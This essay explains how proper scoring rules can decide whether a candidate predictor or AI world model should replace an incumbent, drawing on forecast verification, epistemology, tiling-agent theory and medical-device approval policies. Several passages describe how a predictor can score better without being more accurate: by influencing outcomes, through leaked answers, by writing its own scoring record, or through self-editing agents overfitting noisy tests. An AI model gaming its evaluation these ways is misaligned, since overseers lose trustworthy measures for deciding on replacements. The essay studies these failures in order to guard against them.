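# Does a better accuracy score show a better predictor? Proper scoring rules as a test for replacing a world model

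## Predictors, proper scores and the decision to replace one predictor with another

A probability forecast states as a number how likely an event is, such as a 70 per cent chance of rain tomorrow or a 5 per cent chance that a discharged patient will be back in hospital within a month. A scoring rule is a formula that grades such a forecast against what later happened, and the average grade over many events is the usual measure of a forecaster's performance. The method began in meteorology. Economists adopted it to find out what people believe, and it is now used in machine learning too. The loss that developers minimise when they train large language models is the logarithmic rule with its sign reversed, as Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*.

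People also use scores to choose between predictors. Suppose an organisation, or an artificial agent acting on its own, relies on one predictor (the incumbent) and someone proposes another (the candidate). The predictor might be a weather model or a world model, the part of an agent that estimates what the agent will observe next and what its actions would bring about. Both predictors have issued forecasts, and the outcomes have been recorded. A licensing rule determines whether the candidate may replace the incumbent. Under the simplest such rule, the overseers average each predictor's scores over the record and install the one with the better average. This is close to standard practice. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) describes the same comparison, in which the forecaster with the lower average loss is preferred.

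Theorists of self-modifying agents have also studied this decision. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after finding a formal proof that the rewrite is more useful than continuing as before, which includes searching for further proofs. In *Statistical Gödel Machines* (2025), Wu, Yin and colleagues argue that the necessary model and proof are hard to obtain in practice for a complex learning system, and they replace the proof with a statistical test on data. Institutions have never had such a proof, so weather services rely on track records when they change forecasting systems, as do hospitals when they update models of patient risk. In 2021 Feng and colleagues proposed protocols for automatically approving updates to medical prediction models by comparing each new version with approved ones on fresh data.

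### Proper scoring rules

For a single yes-or-no event, let p be the forecast probability and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier loss, which Glenn Brier introduced in 1950, is (p − y)². The logarithmic loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better for both. They differ most in how they penalize confident mistakes. The Brier loss never exceeds 1, while the logarithmic loss is infinite if the forecaster gave zero probability to something that then occurred.

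A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster who believes the probability to be q gets the best expected score by reporting q, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. For the Brier loss the check takes one line. A forecaster who believes q and reports p expects to lose

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The report p affects the expected loss only through (p − q)², which is zero when p = q and positive otherwise. If a predictor's belief is q = 0.7, an honest report has an expected loss of 0.21. Exaggerating to 0.9 raises the loss to 0.25, and reporting certainty raises it to 0.30. Under the logarithmic rule, reporting p instead of q increases the expected loss by q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is also positive unless p = q.

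Some natural-looking scoring rules are improper. Suppose the forecaster's score is the probability she gave to whatever happened, so that a forecast of 0.7 for rain scores 0.7 if it rains and 0.3 if it stays dry. If she believes the probability of rain is 0.7 and reports p, her expected score is 0.3 + 0.4p. She maximizes it by reporting p = 1, a certainty she does not have. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) discusses this linear score and several other improper rules that people have used in practice.

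The letter q can stand for either the forecaster's own belief or the true probability of the event. If q is the forecaster's belief, the calculation is about honesty, because the forecaster expects the best score from reporting that belief. If q is the true probability, the calculation is about accuracy, because the forecast with the best expected score is the one that matches q. A licensing rule needs the reading about accuracy, because a candidate's honest forecast may still be wrong.

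On either reading, the argument keeps q fixed while p varies. John McCarthy, better known for the programming language Lisp, included this condition when he gave the first clear statement of propriety in 1956. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) quotes his assumption that neither the forecaster nor the person who pays for the forecast can influence the predicted event. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled that his 1956 paper was about paying a weatherman so that he states his real probabilities. The assumption was easy to grant in that example because a weatherman does not affect the rain. The paper also dealt with how to get him to carry out costly experiments that the client would want done. A proper score does not settle this by itself, because it rewards him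 for reporting what he knows but may give him too little reason to find out more.

### Accuracy and predictability in one score

Let S(p, q) be the expected score of forecast p when the true probabilities are q, with the sign chosen so that higher is better; for the Brier rule, S is minus the expected loss. Write G(q) for S(q, q), the expected score of a perfectly accurate forecast, and D(p, q) for the shortfall S(q, q) − S(p, q), which statisticians call the divergence. Then

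S(p, q) = G(q) − D(p, q).

This is only an algebraic rearrangement, but propriety guarantees that D is never negative and that G is convex, meaning that it curves upward like a bowl. For any fixed forecast, the expected score is a weighted average of the score if the event happens and the score if it does not, so it is a straight line in q. G(q) is the height of the highest of these lines at each q, and the upper edge of a family of straight lines is always convex.

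Gneiting and Raftery prove the converse as well. Setting aside some technical conditions on infinite scores, every convex G generates a proper rule, and every strictly convex G a strictly proper one. For a yes-or-no event the recipe is to draw G, draw the tangent that touches it at the forecast p, and pay the forecaster the tangent's height at 1 if the event happens or its height at 0 if it does not. In symbols, S(p, q) = G(p) + G′(p)(q − p). The divergence is the vertical gap at q between the curve and this tangent. For the Brier rule G(q) is −q(1 − q) and D(p, q) is (p − q)², which are the two pieces of the one-line calculation with their signs reversed. The quantity q(1 − q) is the outcome uncertainty, the expected loss that remains even for a perfect forecast. It is 0.25 for a fair coin and zero for a sure thing. (Conventions vary: Waghmare and Ziegel count losses and so have a concave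 function where Gneiting and Raftery have a convex one, and the latter's Brier score adds up both outcomes, which doubles every figure.)

Now compare an incumbent that forecasts p₀ when the truth is q₀ with a candidate that forecasts p₁ when the truth is q₁. The candidate's expected advantage is

S(p₁, q₁) − S(p₀, q₀) = [D(p₀, q₀) − D(p₁, q₁)] + [G(q₁) − G(q₀)],

the fall in divergence plus the change in G. Only the fall in divergence is a gain in accuracy. If both predictors face the same events and neither has any effect on them, q₁ equals q₀, the change in G vanishes, and the simple licensing rule is measuring what its users think it is measuring. When the true probabilities differ, things can go badly wrong, as in this invented example.

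| | Forecast | True probability | Divergence | Outcome uncertainty | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.0100 | 0.2500 | 0.2600 |
| Candidate A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |
| Candidate B | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.0400 | 0.0475 | 0.0875 |

Candidate A is perfect and improves on the incumbent by 0.01. Candidate B's forecast is twice as far from the truth as the incumbent's, but its expected loss is about a third as large. Part of this asymmetry is general. Greater accuracy can improve a candidate's score over the incumbent's by at most the incumbent's own divergence, which is small if the incumbent is good, whereas a change in predictability can improve it by up to 0.25 per event. A large improvement in score over a good incumbent should therefore make overseers a little suspicious.

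q₁ usually differs from q₀ because the two predictors forecast different events. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only over the same set of situations, since some places and seasons have more predictable weather than others. Meteorologists often try to correct for this with a skill score, which measures a forecaster's score relative to that of a reference forecast such as the historical average. This correction generally makes a proper score improper, although for the Brier skill score the benefit of misreporting becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

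Using the same events does not help if the forecast is performative, meaning that it changes an event's probability, as a newspaper's prediction of a bank run might. Oesterheld and colleagues write f(p) for the true probabilities after forecast p is announced, so the expected score becomes S(p, f(p)) = G(f(p)) − D(p, f(p)). A predictor can now raise its expected score by choosing a forecast that increases G(f(p)). As a result, the forecast with the best expected score is not, in general, a fixed point, which is a forecast that is accurate after it is announced.

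Even when conditions don't change, the size of an error depends on the scoring rule. Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper rules can rank two imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. Suppose the true probability is 0.10, the incumbent gives 0.25 and the candidate gives 0.001. The Brier divergences are 0.0225 for the incumbent and about 0.0098 for the candidate, so the candidate wins. Under the logarithmic rule they are about 0.07 and 0.37, so the incumbent wins. Propriety determines which forecast is best, but the ranking of the others depends on which rule the evaluator picks. Two predictors being compared are nearly always both imperfect, so this choice is a serious one if rare disasters matter.

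### Murphy's decomposition

Nobody observes q. The overseers have a list of forecasts and outcomes, and the usual way to take a Brier loss apart with nothing else to hand comes from Allan Murphy's *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). Sort the N events into groups that share the same forecast. In group k, let the forecast be pₖ, the number of events nₖ and the observed frequency oₖ, and let ō be the frequency over all the events together. Then the average Brier loss is

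Σ (nₖ/N)(pₖ − oₖ)² − Σ (nₖ/N)(oₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō),

or reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. Reliability, in spite of the name, is a penalty, and zero is the best value. *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* offers an easier way to think of the terms. Reliability is the loss that one would save by recalibrating, that is, by replacing each forecast with the frequency that actually followed it. Resolution is what those recalibrated forecasts save over stating the overall frequency every time. Bröcker, in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008), extended the split from the Brier rule to proper scores in general and showed that a better-informed forecaster, in a precise sense, gains in resolution.

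In an invented record of 100 days, it rains on 50. One forecaster gives a 0.5 probability of rain every day and has a loss of 0.25, all of it from the uncertainty term. Another gives 0.8 on 50 days, 45 of which are wet, and 0.2 on the other 50, 5 of which are wet. Her reliability term is 0.01 and her resolution term is 0.16, so her loss is 0.01 − 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.10. Recalibrating her forecasts to 0.9 and 0.1 would reduce it to 0.09.

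These terms do not match G and D one for one. The true probabilities may still vary among events that share a forecast, and the average squared spread within these groups is the unresolved variation. Over a long record, the average divergence is reliability plus unresolved variation, and the average outcome uncertainty is Murphy's uncertainty minus all the variation in q, both resolved and unresolved. Adding the two cancels the unresolved variation and leaves Murphy's formula. If the true probabilities in the example were 0.9 and 0.1, the forecaster who always gave 0.5 had a divergence of 0.16 and the better-informed one had 0.01, while both faced the same outcome uncertainty of 0.09. Better resolution on the same unaffected events is therefore a gain in accuracy.

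Statistical correction after the fact can improve a predictor's reliability but not its resolution, as Zhu and Ebert explain in their material on forecast verification. If a candidate's only advantage is better reliability, the overseers deciding whether to license it might do as well to recalibrate the incumbent and keep it.

The split cannot distinguish a predictor that has information about events from one that influences them. Suppose 100 events are fair coin tosses unless something interferes, and a candidate's forecasts change the probabilities, so that a forecast of 0.8 raises the probability to 0.9 and a forecast of 0.2 lowers it to 0.1. If the candidate issues 50 of each, its expected record is identical to the rain record, with resolution at 0.16 and uncertainty still at 0.25, even though it had no information about the coins. An incumbent that forecast 0.5 and did not influence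 the tosses had a divergence of zero. The candidate is therefore less accurate by 0.01, but it gets a better score because its influence reduces outcome uncertainty by 0.16.

### Chance and corrupted records

The scores discussed so far are expected scores, but a licensing rule must use measured ones. On a short record, the worse predictor often scores better. Suppose, in another invented example, that a series of independent events each have a probability of 0.6, that the incumbent gives exactly 0.6 and that the candidate gives 0.7. Over ten events, the candidate scores better if seven or more happen, which has a probability of about 38 per cent. Over a hundred events it needs at least 66, and the probability is still about 13 per cent. Allowing for this requires the statistics of comparison. Chance also affects Murphy's terms, because the frequencies in small groups differ from the overall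 frequency by luck, and these differences count as resolution. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* shows that decomposing the score of a finite record therefore makes the score that recalibration could achieve look better than it is.

Collecting more of the same data will not fix a corrupted record. Leakage is any route by which the answers reach the predictor before its forecasts are scored. If a candidate has seen the results of 20 out of 100 coin tosses, it can have a loss of zero on those and 0.25 on the rest, for an average of 0.20, while an incumbent that has not seen them averages 0.25. The candidate's forecasts of the next hundred tosses will be no better than the incumbent's. A predictor may also influence the record used to score it. If a doctor copies a model's provisional diagnosis into the patient's file, and the model is later scored against that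 file, the two will agree whatever illness the patient had. A performative forecast is different because it makes the event itself more predictable, and the record of that event is accurate. Wu and colleagues make their guarantees conditional on keeping the evaluator, the access to test data and the running account of past tests out of the candidate's reach.

A candidate's measured advantage may be any mixture of the following, and they differ in how long they last:

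- Its forecasts are closer to the true probabilities. This is the gain in accuracy, and it should carry over to further events of the same kind.
- It forecast easier events than the incumbent did. The advantage disappears once both forecast the same ones.
- Its forecasts made the events easier to predict. This can go on for as long as people act on them, and a longer record will only confirm it.
- It was lucky. Luck averages out, though slowly when the two predictors are close.
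- Answers leaked to it. The benefit ends with the first events whose outcomes nobody knew at the time of the forecast.
- It helped to write the record. Here the good scores continue until someone checks the record against an independent source.

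## What a predictor can expect of its replacement

People can make a licensing decision by looking at a record of scores. An agent working alone may have to make it in advance, using the only probabilities it has, which are the incumbent's. If it uses those probabilities to calculate each predictor's expected Brier loss, and installs the candidate only if the candidate's loss is lower, it will never replace the incumbent. The Brier score is strictly proper, which is a reason to use it, but strict propriety also means that any forecast different from the incumbent's has a higher expected loss under the incumbent's probabilities.

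### Immodesty

Suppose the incumbent gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.5 and a rival always gives 0.8. Calculated with the incumbent's probability, the expected squared error is 0.25 for its own forecast and 0.25 + (0.8 − 0.5)² = 0.34 for the rival's. Under any strictly proper score, a coherent set of probabilities for many events also "expects itself to be best", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) puts it. Philosophers call this immodesty, a term that goes back to David Lewis.

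An immodest incumbent can never approve a rival whose forecasts it already knows, unless they are identical to its own. It would reject even the true probabilities if it received them as a bare list of numbers. Changing to an improper scoring rule is not much of a remedy, because the incumbent might then approve a rival for no reason. James Joyce argued in 2009 that under such a rule, an agent with some coherent set of probabilities would expect an alternative set to score at least as well as its own, so it could rationally adopt the alternative with no new evidence.

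### A rival with a barometer

An incumbent can expect a candidate to score better than it does if the candidate has information the incumbent lacks. In an invented example, a second rival reads a barometer that is right 80 per cent of the time, on wet and dry days alike, and forecasts 0.8 or 0.2 accordingly. The incumbent has no barometer and cannot tell which forecast the rival will make, but it can calculate the rival's expected loss. The forecast will be on the right side of 0.5 four times in five, for a loss of 0.04, and on the wrong side once in five, for a loss of 0.64. The average is 0.16, below the incumbent's own expected loss of 0.25, so the incumbent should license this rival.

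These results are consistent because they use different probabilities of rain. While the incumbent's probability stays at 0.5, it expects a loss of 0.34 from a forecast of 0.8 and, by symmetry, the same from 0.2. Once it learns that the barometer rival has forecast 0.8, its own probability should also be 0.8, and its expected loss for that forecast is 0.16. An agent that inspected the candidate's forecasts one at a time without learning from them would reject every one and never notice that they were worth having.

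A general formula covers both rivals. Let r be the candidate's forecast, which the incumbent does not yet know, and let m(r) be the probability the incumbent would give to rain on learning r. If the incumbent's present probability is q, its expected Brier loss for the candidate is

q(1 − q) − Var[m(r)] + E[(r − m(r))²],

where the variance and the average run over the forecasts the incumbent thinks possible. These are Murphy's terms (uncertainty, resolution and reliability), worked out from the incumbent's beliefs instead of from a record. The fixed rival teaches the incumbent nothing, so the resolution term is zero and its miscalibration costs 0.09. The barometer rival has no miscalibration in the incumbent's eyes and a resolution of 0.09. The incumbent should expect a lower loss from a candidate exactly when the second term is larger than the third.

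### The value of information

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved a general theorem about evidence that explains why the barometer helps. Suppose someone must choose an act and can first make a free observation. If she chooses now, she gets the act with the best average over all the possible observations. If she waits, she can pick the best act for each observation. Waiting cannot have a lower expected value, since she could still pick the same act whatever she observed, and it has a higher one if there is any chance that the observation will change her choice. Frank Ramsey had reached the result earlier in an unpublished note, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds another forerunner of the argument in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

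Issuing a forecast is an act whose payoff is the score, so the theorem applies directly to predictors. The incumbent's expected score after a free observation is the average of G over its possible updated probabilities. Because G is convex, this average is never below G at the incumbent's present probability. In the barometer example, the expected score rises from −0.25 to −0.16. If the rule is strictly proper, the expected score rises whenever the observation might change the incumbent's probabilities, even if no practical decision depends on the observation.

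Good assumed that the agent maximizes expected utility, has precise probabilities, and will update by conditionalisation (replacing its probabilities with its earlier probabilities conditional on the evidence), and that making the observation does not affect the events that matter to the choice. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended Good's result to evidence that the agent learns only with some uncertainty. But *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the result does not extend to agents with imprecise probabilities under the plausible existing decision theories for them. Campbell-Moore and Salow also found that agents who give extra weight to bad outcomes are sometimes required to refuse free evidence, even when they care only about accuracy.

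Good's theorem takes the response to the evidence as given. Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, asked which response an agent should want, and proved that conditionalisation is the unique updating rule that maximizes expected epistemic utility, which here means the expected score. They assume strict propriety and evidence that will tell the agent which one of a known list of exclusive and exhaustive possibilities is true. The proof applies immodesty to each possibility separately. Given a high barometer reading, the incumbent's conditional probability of rain is some definite number, and by strict propriety it expects the best score from reporting that number. The best plan overall is the one that is best for every reading. (Where the evidence does not come from such a list, Miriam Schoenfield showed that the best plan is to conditionalise on the fact of having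 received the evidence, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains.)

Among all the rivals that could read the barometer, the incumbent expects the best score from the one that responds to it as the incumbent would have. It expects a loss of 0.17 from a rival that forecasts 0.7 and 0.3, and 0.1825 from one that forecasts 0.95 and 0.05. If the barometer is really right 95 per cent of the time, the rival that forecasts 0.95 and 0.05 has a true expected loss of 0.0475, while the one that responds as the incumbent would have has a loss of 0.07. The incumbent would license either of these two in place of itself, but given a choice it would pick the one with the higher true loss.

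### Deferring to a different predictor

A candidate is seldom just the incumbent with an extra instrument. It may have a different architecture and different training data, and the incumbent then has to decide how far to defer to its opinions. The traditional principle, Reflection, requires an agent to adopt an expert's probabilities on learning what they are. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, argue that this is too strict, because it rules out deference to any expert who is unsure of being the expert. Suppose the incumbent learns that the best available predictor has the probabilities ρ. It is now certain that ρ belongs to the best predictor. If that predictor is itself unsure of this, ρ gives it a probability below 1, and the incumbent cannot match ρ on the point. (Dorst and colleagues call such an expert modest. The word has nothing to do with the immodesty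 of strictly proper rules.)

A popular repair is to adopt the opinions the expert would have if it also learned that it was the expert, but this is far too lenient. Suppose there are two possibilities and the "expert" always gives 0.8 to the false one. Anyone who knew this about the expert could work out the truth from its opinions, and so could the expert if told that those opinions were the expert's. This expert therefore satisfies the repaired principle, even though anyone who let it choose their bets would lose every time.

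Dorst and colleagues propose that deferring to an expert means preferring, for any decision, to have it made using the expert's probabilities. They prove that this is equivalent to a condition they call Total Trust. Under Total Trust, for any quantity and any threshold t, if the agent learned only that the expert's estimate was at least t, its own estimate would be at least t too. For example, if the incumbent learned only that the forecast chance of rain was at least 80 per cent, it should think rain at least 80 per cent likely.

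An incumbent can trust a candidate in this sense without copying its numbers. The post *Local Trust* describes a weather forecaster, Alice, who is somewhat overconfident, so that when she gives a 75 per cent chance of rain, the best estimate is 70 per cent. One may still do better by letting her decide. Suppose, using invented frequencies, that her forecasts of 0.75 or more are split evenly between 0.75, when it rains 70 per cent of the time, and 0.95, when it rains 95 per cent of the time. Given only that her forecast is at least 0.75, the probability of rain is 82.5 per cent, so the condition holds at that threshold. Combining her forecast with one's own information would be better still, so an incumbent in this position might reasonably keep the candidate as an adviser instead of stepping aside for it.

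Dorst and colleagues, building on earlier work by Levinstein, show that an agent totally trusts an expert about a quantity if and only if it expects the expert's estimate to be at least as accurate as its own under every strictly proper way of scoring such estimates. A better expected Brier score alone guarantees very little. Suppose a rival reads the 80 per cent barometer and forecasts 0.99 or 0.01. The incumbent expects a Brier loss of about 0.196 from the rival and 0.25 from itself, which favours the rival. Under the logarithmic rule it expects about 0.93 from the rival and 0.69 from itself, so it should refuse the replacement. If a ticket costs 0.90 and pays 1 if it rains, the incumbent would never buy it, but the rival will buy whenever its forecast is 0.99, at an expected loss of 0.10 a ticket by the incumbent's probabilities.

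Even the full range of proper rules is not enough if they grade only yes-or-no forecasts. Dorst and colleagues give an example in which an agent assigns probabilities of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27 to three possible states of the world. The agent expects an expert to be more accurate than itself on every yes-or-no question, by every standard rule. But whatever the expert's opinions turn out to be, the expert will accept a gamble that pays 29 in the first state and loses 3 in the second and 13 in the third. The agent expects to lose 0.26 on that gamble. This matters for world models in particular because an agent uses them to choose actions, and the payoff of an action, like that of the gamble, depends on the state of the world.

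Immodesty returns in one respect, because an agent can trust an expert totally only if its own probabilities are a weighted average of those it thinks the expert might have. The barometer rival meets this condition, since the incumbent's 0.5 lies between 0.8 and 0.2. The fixed rival doesn't, and neither does any candidate that the incumbent is sure will forecast between 0.7 and 0.9. So an incumbent can trust a candidate that might disagree with it in either direction, but if it can predict the direction, it should change its own forecast now or withhold its trust.

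### Successors whose thoughts cannot be predicted

The barometer rival is easy to predict except for one reading. But a more capable successor may reach conclusions through reasoning the incumbent could not have done, and an agent that rewrites its own code has to approve such successors in advance. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied this problem for agents that reason by formal proof. They wanted "tiling" agents, whose decision systems approve the construction of very similar agents, which do the same in turn, so the design repeats like tiles on a floor.

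The simplest design fails because of Löb's theorem. Suppose an agent takes an action only if it can prove, in some formal theory T, that the action is safe, and it considers building a second agent that follows the same rule. It cannot foresee the second agent's individual actions, so it must argue generally that any action the second agent takes will be safe because T will have proved it safe. This argument assumes that whatever T proves about safety is true. By Löb's theorem, a consistent theory of this kind can prove "if T proves this statement, then it is true" only for statements it can already prove. The first agent therefore cannot complete the argument within T, even though the second agent reasons exactly as it does. It can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory, but then each generation has to be weaker than the one before. This problem, called the Löbian obstacle, is almost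 the reverse of immodesty, in which a predictor under a strictly proper rule rates itself above every known rival.

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the obstacle does not arise in the same way for agents that reason with probabilities. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) try to turn this observation into positive results. They say that one agent trusts another if it does not prefer to modify the other when given the opportunity. Trust is relative to a list of possible modifications, and the two agents may be the same machine at different times. The paper also adopts what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called the Vingean principle, that such results should cover a trustor that cannot predict the trustee's actions and must rely on more abstract knowledge of how the trustee decides.

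Their agents follow updateless decision theory, in which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it observed anything. One version uses a single calculation to choose a complete policy, which is a response to every possible observation. If the environment rewards only outward behaviour, an ordinary policy can achieve anything that self-modification can, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the calculation settles everything in advance, leaving no later decision for the agent to trust.

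The other version chooses each response separately, and it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must press a red or green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between, and gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks its other self will probably press red, it presses red. Such an agent would have a reason to modify itself, so a theorem about trust has to exclude these cases. The main theorem in *Understanding Trust* makes five assumptions:

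- A self-modification changes only one response and cannot force further modifications.
- Forcing a response is worth exactly as much as giving that response freely.
- The agent is certain that its best choice at a later decision, taken alone, is also the best choice as part of a joint plan.
- It knows the rule by which it will decide, though not what the rule will recommend.
- It expects its later choice to achieve at least the value of the best joint plan.

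In the proof, the most a self-modification could do is force the later self to carry out its half of the best joint plan. The agent already expects its later self to do this, or to do as well, so it gains nothing from the self-modification.

Much of the argument depends on the last assumption, as Demski and colleagues acknowledge. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and they regard it as almost a violation of the Vingean principle. The incumbent in the barometer example has the same kind of knowledge. It can put a figure of 0.16 on a forecast it has not seen because it knows how accurate the barometer is. If a candidate's advantage comes from thinking longer about the same data, the incumbent has no such figure. Good's theorem does not supply one, because it assumes the agent has already drawn every conclusion from what it knows.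 Demski and colleagues would like to build on logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements with limited computing time that comes to treat its own later estimates as reliable. They have only conjectures about a theorem in that setting, and they describe their existing results as mathematical sketches.

A more basic limitation for licensing is that all the expected values in these theorems come from the agent's own prior probabilities, which need not be accurate. An agent with very inaccurate probabilities that met the five assumptions would be willing to leave its equally inaccurate successor alone. This kind of trust therefore gives little help in recognising a better design, though it may protect a good one from being discarded.

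### The incumbent's model of the candidate

The rival's advantage in the barometer example depends on the barometer being right 80 per cent of the time. If the readings are random, the rival's true expected loss is 0.34, the same as that of the rival that always forecasts 0.8. To match the incumbent, the rival needs a barometer that is right 65 per cent of the time. If the only two possibilities are that the barometer is right 80 per cent of the time and that its readings are random, the incumbent should license the rival only if it assigns the first a probability above one half.

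The incumbent's model of the weather also matters. Suppose it is overconfident and gives a 0.95 probability of rain every day, when it rains on only half of the days. Under that model, the expected loss is 0.0475 for the incumbent's forecasts and 0.16 for the barometer rival's, so a choice based on the model would keep the incumbent. The incumbent's true expected loss is 0.4525, but the overconfidence that makes its forecasts poor also makes the rival's look worse by comparison.

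## Comparing candidate and incumbent on data

An incumbent that misjudges both the weather and its rival will not find this out by consulting its own probabilities. It can find out from outcomes. A licensing rule based on data needs no opinion about how the candidate works, only forecasts from both predictors and a record of what happened. A careful version of the rule has five steps:

1. Use old data to look for a promising candidate.
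2. Freeze both predictors, and fix the scoring rule, the source of the test events and the standard of evidence.
3. Have both predictors forecast the same events, whose outcomes neither has seen.
4. For each event, subtract the candidate's loss from the incumbent's.
5. Install the candidate only if these differences are strong evidence that its true average lead is above zero. Otherwise keep the incumbent.

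In the second step, overseers must choose whether to test a trained model or the method that trained it. Wu and colleagues point out that testing one model is not enough to evaluate the method, which might produce a worse model from another random start. Overseers who want to adopt the method have to compare many fresh training runs.

### Paired differences

Suppose the incumbent forecasts p₀ and the candidate forecasts p₁ for the same event, which has true probability q. When we subtract one expected score from the other, the G terms in the first section's formula cancel, which removes the outcome uncertainty. The candidate's expected lead is then D(p₀, q) − D(p₁, q). This holds for each event, so it doesn't matter if the record mixes easy events with hard ones.

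Pairing also removes much of the noise. Under the Brier loss, the difference on a single event has a standard deviation of 2|p₁ − p₀|√(q(1 − q)), which is small when the forecasts are close. In an invented example, every event has a probability of 0.9, the incumbent says 0.8 and the candidate says 0.9, so the candidate's expected lead is 0.01. If both forecast the same independent events, the standard deviation of the difference is 0.06, and 144 events put the expected lead two standard errors above zero. If they forecast separate sets of events, the same precision takes 3,600 events per predictor.

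The cancellation gives limited protection against influence. The candidate in the earlier example raised the probability of heads to 0.9 when it forecast 0.8 and lowered it to 0.1 when it forecast 0.2. Its expected loss was 0.10, against 0.25 for an incumbent that always forecast 0.5 on tosses nobody influenced. If both are scored on the influenced tosses, the outcome uncertainty is 0.09 for each and cancels. But the incumbent's forecast now differs from the probability of heads by 0.4, so its divergence is 0.16 and its loss is still 0.25. The candidate still leads by 0.15, and the whole lead now looks like greater accuracy.

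For the Brier loss, the expected lead is (p₁ − p₀)(2q − p₀ − p₁), which is linear in q. If the candidate's forecast is higher than the incumbent's, anything that makes the event more likely increases the candidate's expected lead. A candidate that forecasts well can also benefit from influencing events. Suppose both predictors are perfect on routine cases, but on unusual cases, where the true probability is 0.2, the candidate says 0.2 and the incumbent says 0.5. The candidate's expected lead is 0.09 on each unusual case and zero on each routine one. If it can make unusual cases more common, its average lead will grow even though neither predictor's accuracy on either kind of case has changed. Paired comparison corrects for differences in difficulty between two sets of events, but it assumes that the candidate did not influence which events occurred or how they turned out.

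### Errors over many replacements

Even in a sound comparison, a useless candidate sometimes passes by luck. If each useless candidate has a 5 per cent chance of passing and 40 are tested one after another, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87 per cent. If there is no test and the better score wins, a candidate that is only as good as the incumbent is accepted about half the time.

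This matters more when the proposals are automatic. ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, considers AI agents that repeatedly edit their own prompts, skills or workflows and keep whatever scores higher on a small set of test tasks. An agent may apply this rule hundreds of times to the same noisy estimate, and so in effect "p-hacks itself", as a researcher does who runs analyses until one comes out significant. The accepted changes then make the agent drift instead of improve. (Using the same test set again and again adds a problem of its own, a form of leakage.)

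Errors can also add up because each accepted candidate becomes the standard for the next. Drug regulators know this problem from non-inferiority trials, which test only whether a new drug is not much worse than the current one. If every drug may be slightly worse than the last, a long series of approvals can end with a poor drug, a decline called bio-creep. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019; published in a journal in 2021) studies the same danger in software and is the source of the protocols for medical prediction models mentioned in the first section.

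They measured each model by its sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) and its specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). An update was acceptable if it was better on at least one measure and no more than 0.05 worse on the other. An acceptable update can therefore improve one measure while lowering the other, and several such updates in a row can produce a model that is worse on both. They simulated six approval policies, running each simulation 50 times. The table gives average sensitivity, and specificity followed much the same pattern.

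| Policy | What it approves | Final sensitivity, proposals slowly worsening | Final sensitivity, proposals rising and falling | Average over time, model retrained on growing data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Only the first model | 0.788 | 0.697 | 0.574 |
| Blind | Every update | Omitted (model became uninformative) | 0.711 | 0.922 |
| Baseline | Updates acceptable relative to the first model | 0.779 | 0.749 | 0.845 |
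| Reset | Updates acceptable relative to the latest model | 0.715 | 0.801 | 0.840 |
| BAC | Updates acceptable relative to every model approved so far, within an error budget | 0.778 | 0.799 | 0.825 |
| BABR | As BAC, but proven improvements refill the budget | 0.777 | 0.799 | 0.825 |

In the first simulation, each proposal was 0.025 worse on one measure and 0.0125 better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated between proposals. Reset, which is closest to what most people would do, averaged nearly ten approved models per run, counting the original, and lost about 0.07 on both measures. BAC and BABR rarely approved anything after the first update. Comparing every update with the first model also prevented most of the decline, but it worked badly in the second simulation, because a model can be far worse than its predecessor and still pass against a weak original. In the last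 column, where nearly every update was an improvement, approving all of them blindly gave the best results.

BAC limits the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window. In these simulations, the limit was 0.2 over 15 time steps. Each test uses part of this allowance until it drops out of the window. Feng and colleagues chose a finite window because a policy whose allowance never renews eventually uses nearly all of it and can then approve hardly anything. They suggest that human experts might do a full review every few years and leave the updates in between to the automatic policy.

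All of this assumes that past data are a guide to future performance. In a simulation where the models' relative merits kept changing, the model in use under BAC ended with a sensitivity of 0.633, whereas keeping the original model would have given 0.773. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) proposes a policy that learns from experience how readily to approve updates and can decline to make a prediction, which incurs a fixed penalty. If conditions change only by limited amounts from one step to the next, the policy's average loss, including penalties for abstaining, will exceed that fixed penalty by at most a chosen margin. Abstaining would give a licensing rule a useful third option when neither predictor can be trusted.

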